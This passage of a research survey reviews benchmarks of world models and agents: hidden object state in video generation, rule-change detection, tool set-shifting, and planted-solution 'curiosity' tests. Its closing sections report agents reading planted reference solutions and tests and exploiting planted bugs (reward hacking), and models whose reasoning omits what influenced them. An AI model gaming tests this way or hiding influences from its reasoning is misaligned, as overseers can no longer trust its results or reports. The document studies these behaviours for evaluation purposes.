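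However, the scores don't isolate the effect of hiding the object. In 14 of the 23 models, the state score was higher after the return than while the object was in view. This doesn't show that hiding an object helps, because the two scores come from different sets of videos. But a score of about 0.6 after the return could reflect a general difficulty in depicting the event. STEVO-Bench's comparison with full view is better evidence that the interruption itself worsens performance.

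WRBench gives more detail about which changes are hardest. When the scene came back into view, state scores were 0.068 lower for events that changed an object's condition than for events that did not, and 0.038 higher for events that moved an object. Gen3C, which keeps a three-dimensional record of the scene, scored 0.711 when an object had moved and 0.559 when it had changed in place. A record of where surfaces used to be can help a model redraw a room, but it doesn't show how a towel there has since been folded. In one family of models, increasing size from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters raised the share of usable returns from 13.8% to 18.2%, but the state score fell from 0.657 to 0.621.

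### Newer benchmarks and their judges

Later studies found much the same. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 360 clips for *MemoBench*, 164 filmed and the rest simulated, in which a changing object leaves the view and comes back. None of the ten models they tested could reliably recover the object. *WorldMemBench* (October 2026) tests nine models on 260 cases. Models that preserved unchanging content well did not necessarily get hidden changes right, and their memory grew worse with each further return.

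*World Observer* (2026), also from October, criticises STEVO-Bench, WRBench and MemoBench for relying on an AI judge to rate whether an object's return looks natural. Such a judge can't verify where the object went while it was hidden. This criticism is strong for a street full of traffic, where many positions would look natural. It is weaker when the outcome is obvious, as with a cat on a bed or a cup that should be fuller than before. MemoBench also avoids part of the problem because each clip includes a recording of what happened, which the researchers compare directly with the generated frames.

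For *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 150 programs that generate animations about hidden or solid objects. In one, two marked boxes close over different objects, swap places and open again, so a model that remembers only where each object was will put it in the wrong box. They trained a model on 1.5 million of these animations, and it ranked third out of 14 in blind comparisons by human raters. Training can therefore improve performance on such tasks. But the test contained two questions from each of the same 150 programs, so the ranking doesn't show that the model would track hidden objects in unfamiliar situations. Nor does a high rank mean that its answers were usually right.

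### A missing state or a faulty picture

When a model draws an empty cup that should be full, it may have no estimate of the hidden water level, or it may have an estimate that doesn't affect the image. Poor overall image quality does not explain this error well, because the cup often looks convincing when it comes back into view, apart from its contents. In WRBench, changing an object in place lowered the score for overall visual quality by only 0.029, and the room around the object stayed sharp.

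Ma and colleagues argue that because Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro can often generate a process in full view, they have internal knowledge of how it should unfold. This is plausible, but the models may have learned how cups fill, something like the transition probabilities T in the notation for beliefs, without applying it to work out how full a particular cup has become while hidden. Drawing the process is also easier in one respect when it stays in full view, because the model can build each frame on the one before. After an interruption, it has to draw a much fuller cup without having drawn the stages in between.

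*Persistent Computational State* (2026) argues that the model always had the ability to remember, but the software around it discarded the state it needed. It also cites evidence that past content can remain in a model's stored computations after the model can no longer retrieve it. This could well explain why a cup vanishes or comes back in a different shape. It is a poor explanation for a cup that comes back at its old level, because the new level was not in any earlier frame and the model has to infer it.

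The errors are also evidence against a simple drawing fault. If models tracked the water level and merely drew it badly, they should draw it too high about as often as too low. Instead, they often draw the last visible state, which suggests that they copy the earlier frames. A model might still have a correct estimate and copy anyway, much as some infants reach for A when they can see the toy at B. The pattern therefore makes it more likely that the models lack a correct estimate, but doesn't prove it.

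Lu and colleagues keep the final state out of their prompts. Repeating each task with a description of what should be in view when the camera returns would help to show whether a model failed to work out the state or failed to draw it. If the model then drew the full cup correctly, it had probably failed to work out the state originally, whereas if it still drew an empty cup, the problem may be in the drawing.

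Researchers could also use the surprise test, which does not require the model to draw. They would show a model two recordings of someone pouring water into a cup, identical until the camera returns to the cup. In one recording the cup is then fuller, and in the other the water is still at its old level. A model that tracks the water but draws it badly should have a higher prediction error for the old level. The test would also need a second pair of recordings in which nobody is pouring, so that the old level is correct. A model that merely prefers unchanged scenes would get that pair right and the first pair wrong.

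## Rules and tools that change without notice

An agent can see that a cup it expected to be full is empty, but a button that does something new may look the same as before, so the agent can discover the change only by pressing it. Two experiments change how an environment works without changing how it looks. In one, the agent knows that a rule will change and must identify when. In the other, the agent's usual tools stop working without warning in the middle of routine office tasks.

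### Exploration without a goal

In WorldTest, a procedure from Warrier and colleagues, the agent first explores an environment for as long as it likes, with no reward or goal. It knows what type of task will follow but none of the details. It then enters a modified version of the environment with a specific goal, which should be hard to reach without knowing how the original works. The score depends only on what the agent does, so people and models can take the same test.

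AutumnBench, published in October 2025 and revised in 2026, applies this procedure to 43 small worlds of coloured cells, most of them 16 cells wide. Some resemble Atari games or the strategy game Nim, and others imitate plant growth or the building of sandcastles. Seventeen of the worlds have random elements. The player can press an arrow key, click a cell or wait for one step, and can reset the world to its starting state while exploring. People see the grid on a screen, while models receive it as rows of colour names. Anything else in the program, such as a timer, is hidden.

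Each world comes with three tasks, for a total of 129. In masked frame prediction, the player steps through a recorded sequence in which part of the grid is eventually covered, then picks from six options what the covered part contains at the end. In planning, the player must make part of the grid match a given pattern without resetting. In change detection, one of the world's rules changes during play, and the player must say when.

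### Finding the moment of change

The instructions for change detection warn the player that a rule will change. The world behaves normally at first. When the player thinks the rule has changed, they press a button to report it, look back through the frames and submit the one where the change first appeared. The correct answer, t*, is the first step at which

P(everything observed so far | the player's actions, the original rules) = 0

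A player can't detect a rule change until they see something the original rules don't allow. Whether they see it may depend on what they do. For example, if a block begins to slide through walls instead of stopping at them, a player who never pushes the block against a wall will never see the change.

Submitting the correct frame or the one before it scores 1, and anything earlier scores 0. A late answer t scores

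1.377 ÷ (1 − x·e⁻ˣ) − 1.178, where x = t ÷ t*

If the change happens at step 20, answering 30 scores 0.89, answering 40 scores 0.71 and answering 60 scores 0.44. However late the answer, the score never drops below about 0.2. This matters for reading the results:

| Model | Change detection | Masked frame prediction | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.8% | 44.2% | 55.8% |
| o3 | 22.2% | 27.9% | 32.6% |
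| Claude 4 Sonnet | 9.5% | 30.2% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.3% | 25.6% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.6% | 25.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.7% | 19.5% | 20.9% |

Warrier and colleagues also ran a program that acts at random. It triggered the change within 1,000 steps with an average probability of 0.80. Any answer submitted after the change scores about 0.2 or more, so if the program had then submitted the last frame, it would have scored at least 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, without understanding any world. Three of the six models scored less than that, and the best scored only six points more. Given the 0.2 minimum, Qwen's average of 7.7% also means that it scored zero on at least three-fifths of the tasks. It must often have reported a change too early or never reached the change, but the average doesn't show which.

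Claude Opus 4.6, which Warrier and colleagues added later to see whether the benchmark was still hard for newer models, did much better than the others at prediction and planning but no better at change detection. With one attempt at each of 43 tasks, differences of a few points between models are unreliable, but an improvement as large as the one in planning would have been visible. Its overall score was 39.9%, and there were still 12 worlds in which no model solved any task. For newer models, the closest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. *Schema* (2026) cites a score of about 20% for Anthropic's Fable-class models on the benchmark's public games, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a model can detect a change in the rules.

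The human score of 90.2% is meant to represent an engaged participant, not the average one. The researchers recruited 517 people, collected 20 attempts at each problem, and took the 80th percentile score for each. On a pass-or-fail task, this method gives a perfect score if only about a quarter of the attempts succeed. People are probably better than these models at learning such worlds, but a person chosen at random could score far below 90%, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

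### Resets and experiments

People and models also explored differently. People reset every world at least once, whereas Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43. People's actions just after a reset also more closely matched their actions just before it. On a score where 1 means the two sequences are the same, people averaged 0.64 and the models between 0.19 and 0.36. This looks like experimentation, because repeating a sequence with one small variation is a good way to isolate the effect of that variation. Warrier and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that resetting causes the better scores.

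People also spent a larger share of their actions waiting, but this comparison is less fair. The human version of the game ran in real time and recorded a wait whenever the player did nothing, while a model had to choose to wait.

An agent that doesn't try waiting can misunderstand how a world works. In one world, a blue cell moves about even when the player does nothing. Claude 4 Sonnet pressed each arrow key and noted that the left key moved the cell right, while the other three moved it left. Its notes from this phase record no attempt to wait. When it later watched a recording in which the cell moved with no key pressed, it noted the difference, then spent many frames looking for a pattern in the movement. An agent that mistakes chance for a rule will keep seeing that rule broken, and in change detection it would probably report a change that had not happened.

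The researchers also measured the share of each program's conditional rules that were triggered at least once during exploration. People triggered 92.5% of them, and the five original models triggered between 69% and 83%. Each model tended to score higher in worlds where it had triggered more of the rules, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4. But seeing a rule in operation is not enough, since Claude 4 Sonnet triggered more of the rules than any other model in this comparison and had the second-lowest score for change detection.

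The models received the full record of their interactions at every step, so lost history doesn't explain their poor scores. Often, they either hadn't run the experiment that would have given them the right evidence or had failed to draw the correct conclusion from it.

### Tools that stop working

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) borrows from the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by a rule, such as matching colours, and learns only whether each choice was right. The examiner then changes the rule without warning. Psychologists distinguish perseveration, which is continuing to use the old rule, from never settling on a rule or losing track of one already found. Infants who reach for location A after a toy has moved to location B show a similar kind of perseveration.

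Ye replaced the cards with software tools. In the main experiment, an agent handles 90 consecutive requests to schedule meetings. It has three groups of five tools for finding a free slot, labelled A, B and C. All 15 tools take the same inputs and are described as doing the same job, but only one group works at any given time. Calls to the others return only a failure message. The agent also has supporting tools for tasks such as comparing time zones, and it must draft an email without sending it.

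Group A works for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then saves the session and continues it in three branches. In the reversal branch, A works again and B fails. In the novel branch, C works for the first time. In the third branch, B keeps working. After another 25 turns, the reversal and novel branches each split again in the same way.

For each period after a shift, Ye calculates the share s of slot-finding calls that went to the working group. Multiplying the shares for successive periods gives what Ye calls set-shifting accuracy:

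Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K

An agent that calls one tool from each group on every turn has a share of 1/3 in every period, so its accuracy after two shifts is 1/9, or 0.11, even though it finds a working tool every time. Ye therefore also reports the proportion of turns in which the agent completed the task. Completion requires at least one call to the working group, calls to all the necessary supporting tools, and no forbidden actions such as sending the email.

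The table covers turns 41 to 65, immediately after the first branching, with 16 runs per model.

| Model | Completed, no shift | Completed, reversal to A | Completed, novel shift to C | Share, no shift | Share, reversal | Share, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
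| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |

### Why the no-shift branch matters

After the reversal, only about half of GPT-5.5's calls went to the working group, the same share as in the no-shift branch, because GPT-5.5 habitually called tools from several groups. Without that branch for comparison, the low share would look like a failure to adapt. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite failed to complete a fifth of its tasks even with no shift, so the reversal probably did not cause most of the failures that followed it.

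In this branch, MiMo-V2.5's share roughly doubled when A started working again because the model had never stopped calling A. It had been calling A and B together, so the increase doesn't show that it quickly relearned an old solution. All branches start from the same saved session and last equally long, so neither a difference in history nor the growing length of the context can explain the differences between them.

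All four models completed fewer tasks after the shift to C than in their own no-shift branches. Completion fell by 11 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 28 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and about 40 for the other two. C was harder to adopt than A, perhaps because it had never worked before. Any agent that had already tried C had good reason to avoid it until both A and B were failing.

Persisting with an old solution accounts for only some of these failures. Ye treated a run as settled on B if at least 80% of its calls went there during the last five turns before the shift. By that measure, 12 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 16 runs and 10 of Gemini's had settled on B. When those runs later missed C, they returned to B in 100% and 93% of cases respectively, which is perseveration in the strict sense. MiMo-V2.5 had settled on B in only two runs, so it failed mostly because it had not formed a clear preference before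 the shift. Claude Opus 4.8, which Ye tested on just six runs, behaved more like GPT-5.5, completing 99% of its tasks after the novel shift while spreading its calls over several groups.

Calling several groups is reasonable when calls use few resources and tools may fail. An agent can succeed this way without any lasting estimate of which group works, so GPT-5.5's high completion rate is weak evidence that it tracked the change. A low share is also weak evidence that it didn't, because an agent could know which group works and still call the others as a precaution.

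### Noticing and carrying on

Agents can register a failure without changing their approach. In one run, MiMo-V2.5 had been making three slot-finding calls per turn, to groups A and B. On the first turn after C became the working group, it made eight calls, all still to A and B, then settled at five per turn. The jump was a reaction to something unexpected, but it did not lead the agent to try C.

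In another run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro committed to A at the start and kept to it through both shifts. On turn 41 it wrote "All failed", took a meeting time from the time-zone tool instead, and drafted the email. It did much the same on the following turns. The agent may have had little reason to do anything else, so this may not have been blind habit. In a run where the same model did find the working group, it proposed the same time and room in its email. The agent could therefore produce a plausible result after a failed lookup, and it received no feedback that the result was unacceptable.

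Ye tested whether the bare failure messages were too uninformative by replacing them with a notice that the tool was temporarily unavailable. This is a weak disclosure condition, since the notice explains the failure but doesn't identify an alternative. Set-shifting accuracy hardly changed for GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though Ye ran only five and four trials, respectively. Telling agents to stay with whatever had just worked and to "switch immediately to a different tool group the moment it fails" had a far larger effect on these two models. GPT-5.5's average accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.86, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose from 0.38 to 0.74. MiMo-V2.5 (0.13 to 0.15) and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (0.25 to 0.32) changed little.

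The first two models could therefore recognise failures and act on them. Their usual behaviour was due more to the policy they followed than to an inability to detect change. The instruction gave them the ideal strategy for this test, so their improvement is not evidence that they would work out such a strategy themselves. It remains unclear why the other two models failed.

### How the tools are described

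In two other settings, with four and five tool groups, Ye also varied how the groups were presented while keeping the underlying tools the same. The competing version presented the groups as rival providers, any of which could do the whole job, while the complementary version presented each group as supplying a different part of the information.

Agents used fewer groups per turn in the competing version in 53 of 64 matched pairs of runs. GPT-5.5 changed most. In one setting, it went from using all five groups per turn to an average of 1.15, and its accuracy rose from 0.00 to 0.28. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite went from 3.5 groups to 1.2 in that setting, but it usually settled on a group that did not work, and its accuracy reached only 0.04.

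The low accuracy in the complementary version should not count against the agents. The descriptions in that version said that all the groups were needed for a full picture, so a careful reader would have called every group. The result shows that a few sentences of description can greatly change how rigid an agent appears, so a measure of surprise based on tool choice has to hold those descriptions constant.

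### Agents that know to look for a change

AutumnBench and Ye's test differ most in what they tell the agent. AutumnBench agents know that a rule will change, so they can search for anomalies and may find the right one without relying on expectations formed during exploration. The world behaves normally at the start of the test, so an attentive player could learn how it works then and notice the later change. Testing players who had not explored would show how much exploration contributes. All of AutumnBench's change-detection tasks also contain a change. Adding some without one, as Ye did with the no-shift branch, would show how often agents report changes that never happened.

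Ye's agents had no such warning, so any adjustment they made was spontaneous. But an agent can switch tools without any belief about the past. An agent that reads "failed" and tries the next tool on the list is responding to the latest message, and could do so without remembering which group of tools used to work. An agent may also notice that its favourite tools have stopped working and keep using them out of habit or indifference.

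A combined test could give agents no warning, include some runs in which nothing changes, and ask at the end whether anything had changed and when. An agent that answered correctly but had kept calling the failed tools would have had the evidence and not acted on it. Its answer would not show whether it had noticed the change at the time or worked it out only when asked.

### How quickly an agent could know

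Ye's tools either always work or always fail, so if a tool that has worked on every previous turn fails once, something has changed, and an ideal agent could switch immediately. Ordinary tools sometimes fail for temporary reasons, which limits how fast even an ideal agent can detect a lasting change.

Suppose the working group's tools succeed 90% of the time, and the other groups' tools succeed 20% of the time. Before each call there is a 4% chance that the working group has changed. An agent has just had a long run of successes with its usual tool, so before the next call it gives a probability of 0.04 to a shift. The call fails. A failure has probability 0.8 if the group has changed and 0.1 if it has not, so by Bayes' rule the probability of a shift becomes

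(0.04 × 0.8) ÷ (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 0.25

At this point the agent should still think its tool is probably fine. Before the second call, the prediction step adds the chance of a shift since the first, giving 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.28. A second failure raises this to 0.76. The table continues the calculation and shows the results for less reliable working tools and for rarer shifts.

| Failures in a row | Working tools succeed 90%, shift chance 4% | Working tools succeed 70%, shift chance 4% | Working tools succeed 90%, shift chance 0.1% |
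|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 76% | 30% | 7% |
| 3 | 96% | 56% | 37% |
| 4 | over 99% | 79% | 82% |

Noise and a low expectation of change both slow detection. An ideal agent that thinks shifts are rare needs four failures to become as confident of a change as one that thinks they are more common would be after about two. Even perfect reasoners would therefore show part of any difference between warned and unwarned agents. A lucky success also delays detection. In the first column, a success after the first failure would lower the probability of a change from 25% to 8%.

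But an agent can act before it is convinced. If trying another group takes only one extra call, it may be worth doing at 25% confidence, and the result will be informative. Random failures can justify waiting briefly before abandoning a tool, but not going dozens of turns without testing an alternative.

Agents also need a rule for deciding when an observation is odd enough to matter. Warrier and colleagues propose that systems predicting the next frame should report a change when an observation's surprise, −log p, exceeds a set multiple of the average surprise they expect. That way, they don't report a change every time a fair coin lands heads. But the rule applies to one frame at a time, so if it is sensitive enough to react when a tool that works 90% of the time fails, it will raise a false alarm on a tenth of calls even when the tool hasn't changed.

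*GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026) describes a memory system that waits for several surprises in a row before it rechecks what it has stored. With the numbers above and a threshold of three, a working tool would trigger a recheck by chance in only one of every thousand sets of three calls. After a real shift, the next three calls would all fail only about half the time, so detection would often take longer. The paper also derives how many trials are enough to learn the new behaviour once a change is suspected. For an action with two possible outcomes, its formula gives about 220 trials to estimate the probability of success to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. Fewer might be enough, but the figure illustrates that an agent can detect a change long before it can estimate the new odds accurately.

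AutumnBench avoids part of this problem by defining the change as the first observation that would have been impossible under the original rules. A player who knows those rules perfectly can detect the change from one frame, but a player who has only explored the world cannot always tell an impossible event from a rare one. An event that never happened in 30 independent trials could still have a probability of nearly 10%. Exploring more lets a player be more confident that an unfamiliar event breaks a rule.

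*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tests agents in a grid game where they must collect three keys and leave through a door. The agent sees only nearby cells and sometimes misreads them, its moves can fail at random, and conditions such as the reliability of movement can shift every 25 steps. GPT-5.2 won 48% of games on the smallest grid and 26% on the largest, while Gemini 3 Pro won 50% and 38%. The game's log announces notable events, including these shifts, but doesn't explain their effects. The losses are therefore more likely to reflect difficulty in working out the new conditions, or in playing well under them, than failure to notice the change.

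## Solutions left where the agent can find them

An agent that does badly after a rule changes may have noticed the change but failed to form a new plan. In April 2026, Engländer and colleagues made planning much easier by leaving a complete answer to the task in the agent's environment. An agent that notices the answer only has to open it and follow it. They call this method solution injection and use it to measure "environmental curiosity", the ability to recognise and investigate observations that are unexpected but relevant.

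### Discovery and interaction

The researchers added solutions to three existing benchmarks. Terminal-Bench has 80 command-line tasks, such as processing data or administering a system. In SWE-Bench Verified, agents resolve reported problems in real software projects. In AppWorld, they do everyday jobs such as managing email and calendars by typing commands to simulated apps. For the first two benchmarks, the researchers put a file called solution.sh in the agent's working directory. For AppWorld, they added a solution command to the help page, with a note that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

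The discovery rate is the share of runs in which the solution appears in the output of a command, for example when the agent lists the directory. The interaction rate is the share of all runs in which the agent refers to the solution in a command, for example to read or run it. The researchers measured interaction by searching the agent's commands for the solution's name. This method would count deleting the file as interaction, but would miss an agent that used a wildcard to print every file in the folder.

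Each agent made ten attempts at each task. The researchers also estimated the chance that at least one of k attempts would include an interaction. If c out of n attempts at a task did, the estimate for that task is

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For an agent that interacts in 2 of 10 attempts, this gives 0.2 for a single attempt and 1 − 56/252 = 0.78 for five. The table shows the single-attempt rates, averaged over tasks. Command A is a model from the company Cohere, which the researchers had fine-tuned on terminal tasks.

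| Benchmark | Model | Discovery | Interaction | Interaction ÷ discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% | 46% |
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% | 63% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command A | 79.7% | 50.3% | 63% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% | 18% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% | 11% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Command A | 93.9% | 14.8% | 16% |
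| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld | Command A | 90.8% | 6.3% | 7% |

Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents ignore the solutions they discover in most runs. All three models did so on SWE-Bench and AppWorld, but on Terminal-Bench only gpt-oss-120b did, while the other two followed up nearly two-thirds of their discoveries. The behaviour also varies between attempts at the same task. Over ten attempts, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution at least once on 82.5% of Terminal-Bench tasks, so it was able to do so, though not reliably.

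The three benchmarks are hard to compare because the instructions differed. On Terminal-Bench, the researchers told agents to investigate every file they discovered before starting the task. On AppWorld, they told agents to run the help command first, which almost guaranteed discovery. On SWE-Bench, they recommended a five-step procedure that began with reading the relevant code. A Terminal-Bench agent that left the file unopened was therefore disobeying an instruction, which the headline figures don't show. An agent that opened it may have been following the instruction without finding the file surprising.

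### A run in AppWorld

In one AppWorld task, gpt-oss-120b had to send a phone message to any of the user's roommates and friends without a Venmo account. It ran the help command and listed the eleven apps it found, including one called "solution". It then reasoned that it needed to find the contacts, so it read the help pages for the phone app and for searching contacts. After seeing that the search required a login, it read the help page for logging in.

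The model had read three more help pages in three turns without trying the command that would have completed the task. It had evidently processed the word "solution", since it copied it. But it was searching the list for a way to reach the contacts, and the phone app provided one.

### What raises and lowers the interaction rate

On Terminal-Bench, more reasoning raised the interaction rate of gpt-oss-120b from 11% at the low setting to 28% at medium and 37% at high. Some of the increase came from better exploration, as the share of runs that discovered the solution rose from 63% to 81%. Among those runs, the share that used the solution also rose, from 18% to 46%. On AppWorld, the interaction rate stayed below 1% at every setting.

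On SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution less often when it had a dedicated file editor as well as a command line. Its interaction rate fell from 17.4% to 11.3% in one harness, Terminus, and from 16.0% to 8.4% in another, SWE-agent. Agents that used the solution did so at about the same point with the editor (median step 18) as without it (step 15), so the editor seems to prevent the investigation rather than delay it. Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents with an editor start editing straight away instead of looking around first.

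The editor also raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate in SWE-agent from 5.8% to 50.8% on the unmodified SWE-Bench. The paper claims that the configurations with the most curiosity also perform best. That holds for the prompts the researchers tested, but not for the editor. Agents with the editor solved more problems but ignored more solutions, perhaps because an agent that already has what it needs has less reason to open an unfamiliar file.

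Prompts made a moderate difference. With a basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution in 23% of Terminal-Bench runs. An instruction to explore first raised this to 29%, and adding an instruction to be curious raised it only to 30%. The instruction to investigate every file, which the researchers adopted as their default, produced the 37% in the table. It also gave the best success rate on the unmodified benchmark, 44.5% compared with 40.0% for the basic prompt.

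The researchers also fine-tuned Command A on different sets of tasks to study the effect of training. On AppWorld, a version trained only on AppWorld tasks interacted with the solution in 3.7% of runs, compared with 6.3% for a version trained on a broader range of terminal tasks. All three narrow training runs had lower rates than any of the broad ones. On unmodified AppWorld tasks, the narrow version succeeded more often in a single attempt (43.8% against 34.7%) but solved slightly fewer tasks over ten attempts (62.0% against 64.3%), which suggests that its approaches were less varied.

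On Terminal-Bench, narrow training reduced the discovery rate from 80% to 65% and the interaction rate from 50% to 41%. Both versions used about 63% of the solutions they discovered, so narrow training made the model explore less there but no more likely to ignore what it found. Training on the benchmark's own type of task does not always lower the interaction rate. On SWE-Bench, a version trained on similar software problems interacted in 21.5% of runs, compared with 14.8% for the version trained on terminal tasks.

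Engländer and colleagues then tried three ways of training agents to use unexpected information. First they selected training examples in which the agent's opening turns were curious. Next they removed files partway through training runs and put them back, to imitate a changing environment. Finally they inserted disruptive turns from which the agent had to recover. None of these raised the interaction rate.

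They suspect that ordinary training causes the problem, because in the expert runs that agents learn from, tool results always fit the expert's plan. This is plausible, and their selection method may have made the problem worse. They kept only the shortest successful run for each task, and inspecting an odd file makes a run longer. But the second and third training attempts included the disruptions that expert runs lack, and neither helped. Either the explanation is incomplete or the training was too limited to have an effect.

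### Traps, file names and reminders

Agents might have avoided the solution because they suspected a trap. To check, the researchers had GLM-4.7 classify every run in which an agent discovered the solution but did not use it. GLM-4.7 read the agent's reasoning and actions for three turns after each appearance of the solution, and found no case of suspicion in any model or benchmark. The researchers checked 50 of its classifications by hand and found the supporting evidence correct.

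Most of these agents either never mentioned the solution or mentioned it without planning to investigate. According to the paper's discussion, their reasoning did not mention it at all. This is nearly true of GLM-4.7 on AppWorld, where 99.6% of the runs contained no mention. But only half of gpt-oss-120b's runs on Terminal-Bench contained no mention. In 45% the agent mentioned the solution but did not plan to investigate it, and in 5% it preferred its own approach.

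Changing the file's name barely affected the interaction rate. On Terminal-Bench, the rate was 37.1% for solution.sh and 37.5% for README.md. On SWE-Bench, it was 8.4% for SOLUTION.sh and 7.0% for a file whose name labeled it as the solution to this specific task and included an instruction to read it first. Engländer and colleagues conclude that their result doesn't depend on the name.

But this stability also raises doubt about what the interaction rate measures. Agents routinely open README files, which usually contain ordinary documentation. If they open a file labelled as the solution no more often, they may be opening both out of routine. Surprise tests normally include a matched control, which here could be a file of the same length and type with an unremarkable name and irrelevant contents. The experiment has no such control, so we can't tell how much of the 37% is ordinary file reading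 and how much is a reaction to something unexpected. The near-zero rates on AppWorld don't have this problem, because there is hardly any interaction to explain.

The researchers also showed that agents can use the solutions. When they put the solution's text in the task prompt, gpt-oss-120b succeeded in 76% of Terminal-Bench runs, compared with 56% when the file was merely present. When they told the agent to find the file and run it, it interacted with the file in 95% of runs and succeeded in 82%. In a milder version, after the file first appeared, they sent a message asking the agent to consider whether anything it had observed could be relevant. The share of runs with an interaction rose from 37% to 53%, and success rose from 56% to 60%.

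Engländer and colleagues infer that agents have the ability to use the file but lack a spontaneous trigger to do so. The effect of the reminder is evidence that many agents could have acted on the file and didn't. But a message that arrives just after the file appears is also a hint that something on the screen matters, and perhaps that using it is acceptable. It could change the behaviour both of agents that hadn't noticed the file and of agents that had noticed it and decided not to use it. Sending the same message at other times would show how much of the effect depends on timing.

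### Seeing, noticing and writing it down

"Discovery" means only that certain text entered the context, and the agent may not have noticed it. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, describes an experiment in which radiologists searched chest scans for nodules. 83% of them failed to report a picture of a gorilla that the experimenters had added, though many had looked directly at it. Shin gave language models written cases that combined a lung nodule with a life-threatening finding. GPT-4o reported the life-threatening finding in almost every case when asked for all significant findings, but in only 8% when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule.

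Shin's result shows that a narrow task can keep information out of an answer even when the model can report it. It doesn't show whether the model failed to register the finding or interpreted the request as excluding it. Solution injection leaves the same question open. *ACCORD* (2026) describes a clearer failure, in which agents contradict information already in their context. It suggests this is more likely when the information is many steps back or buried among irrelevant details. The AppWorld solution was recent but was one of eleven entries in a list.

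Classifying the agents' reasoning may not show whether they noticed the solution, because models do not always write down what influenced them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 12 reasoning models hints that changed their answers, and they acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, studied a situation closer to solution injection. They gave 15 models information about a person's preferences, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, and checked whether the answer followed the preference and whether the reasoning recorded a decision to follow it. They then calculated

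unrecorded influence = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those with a recorded decision)

If half of the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records the decision in 60% of those, the unrecorded influence is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. For every model, including gpt-oss-120b, the unrecorded influence was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the information came from a tool. For information from tools, a second AI model was not clearly better at detecting which answers had followed a preference when it had access to the reasoning.

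An agent also learns of solution.sh from a tool result, so its silence about the file is weak evidence that the file had no effect on it. The finding that no agent suspected a trap means only that none wrote down such a suspicion. However, Gema and colleagues studied cases where the information visibly changed the answer. The runs that GLM-4.7 classified show no sign of any influence, written or otherwise, and the simplest explanation for most of them is still that the agent did not register the file as relevant. A mention is better evidence than silence, much as an infant's diagnostic action is better evidence than inaction, but a mention can be as slight as the word "solution" in a copied list.

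### Curiosity or cheating

An agent may also ignore a ready answer because using it would be cheating. Terminal-Bench's own maintainers give a run on the 2.0 leaderboard a score of zero for reward hacking, which means completing a task through a loophole, such as finding the solution online. Developers have good reason to train models against this, and a model trained this way could fail the curiosity test because it avoided cheating.

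Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran nearly the same experiment on stronger models in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, but counted use of the solution as a fault. They took 89 tasks from a later version of Terminal-Bench, placed each task's reference solution and tests in a folder called admin, and installed software that recorded every access. With no change to the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol accessed the planted files in 34.5% of runs, GLM-5.2 in 44.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. The rate for the solution files alone was about 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39% for GLM-5.2.

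These rates are close to those of the older models in April, so greater capability has not led agents to use planted solutions routinely. The comparison is loose because the files were in a separate folder, the prompts differed, and the rates include any runs in which the agent never found the folder. The similar rates may also have different causes. When the researchers warned agents to avoid unintended ways of solving the task, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell to 15.9% and GLM-5.2's to 25.0%. When they told agents not to access solution or test files, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell to zero, so its use of the files depended heavily on what it had permission to do.

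In one run with the unmodified prompt, Claude Opus 5 read a test file that contained a reference solution and matched its own work to it. It then told the user what it had done and offered to redo the task without the file, a particularly clear sign that it had noticed the file was out of the ordinary. This holds whether the behaviour counts as curiosity, as Engländer and colleagues would classify it, or as a hack, as Roth and colleagues classify it.

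Differences between models also suggest that disposition matters. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) hid solutions in a file system that agents could explore while playing text games. GPT-5.4 read them in none of its runs, gpt-oss-120b in 11% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 56%. But GPT-5.4 exploited planted programming errors in 28% of the relevant runs, so it doesn't refuse shortcuts in general.

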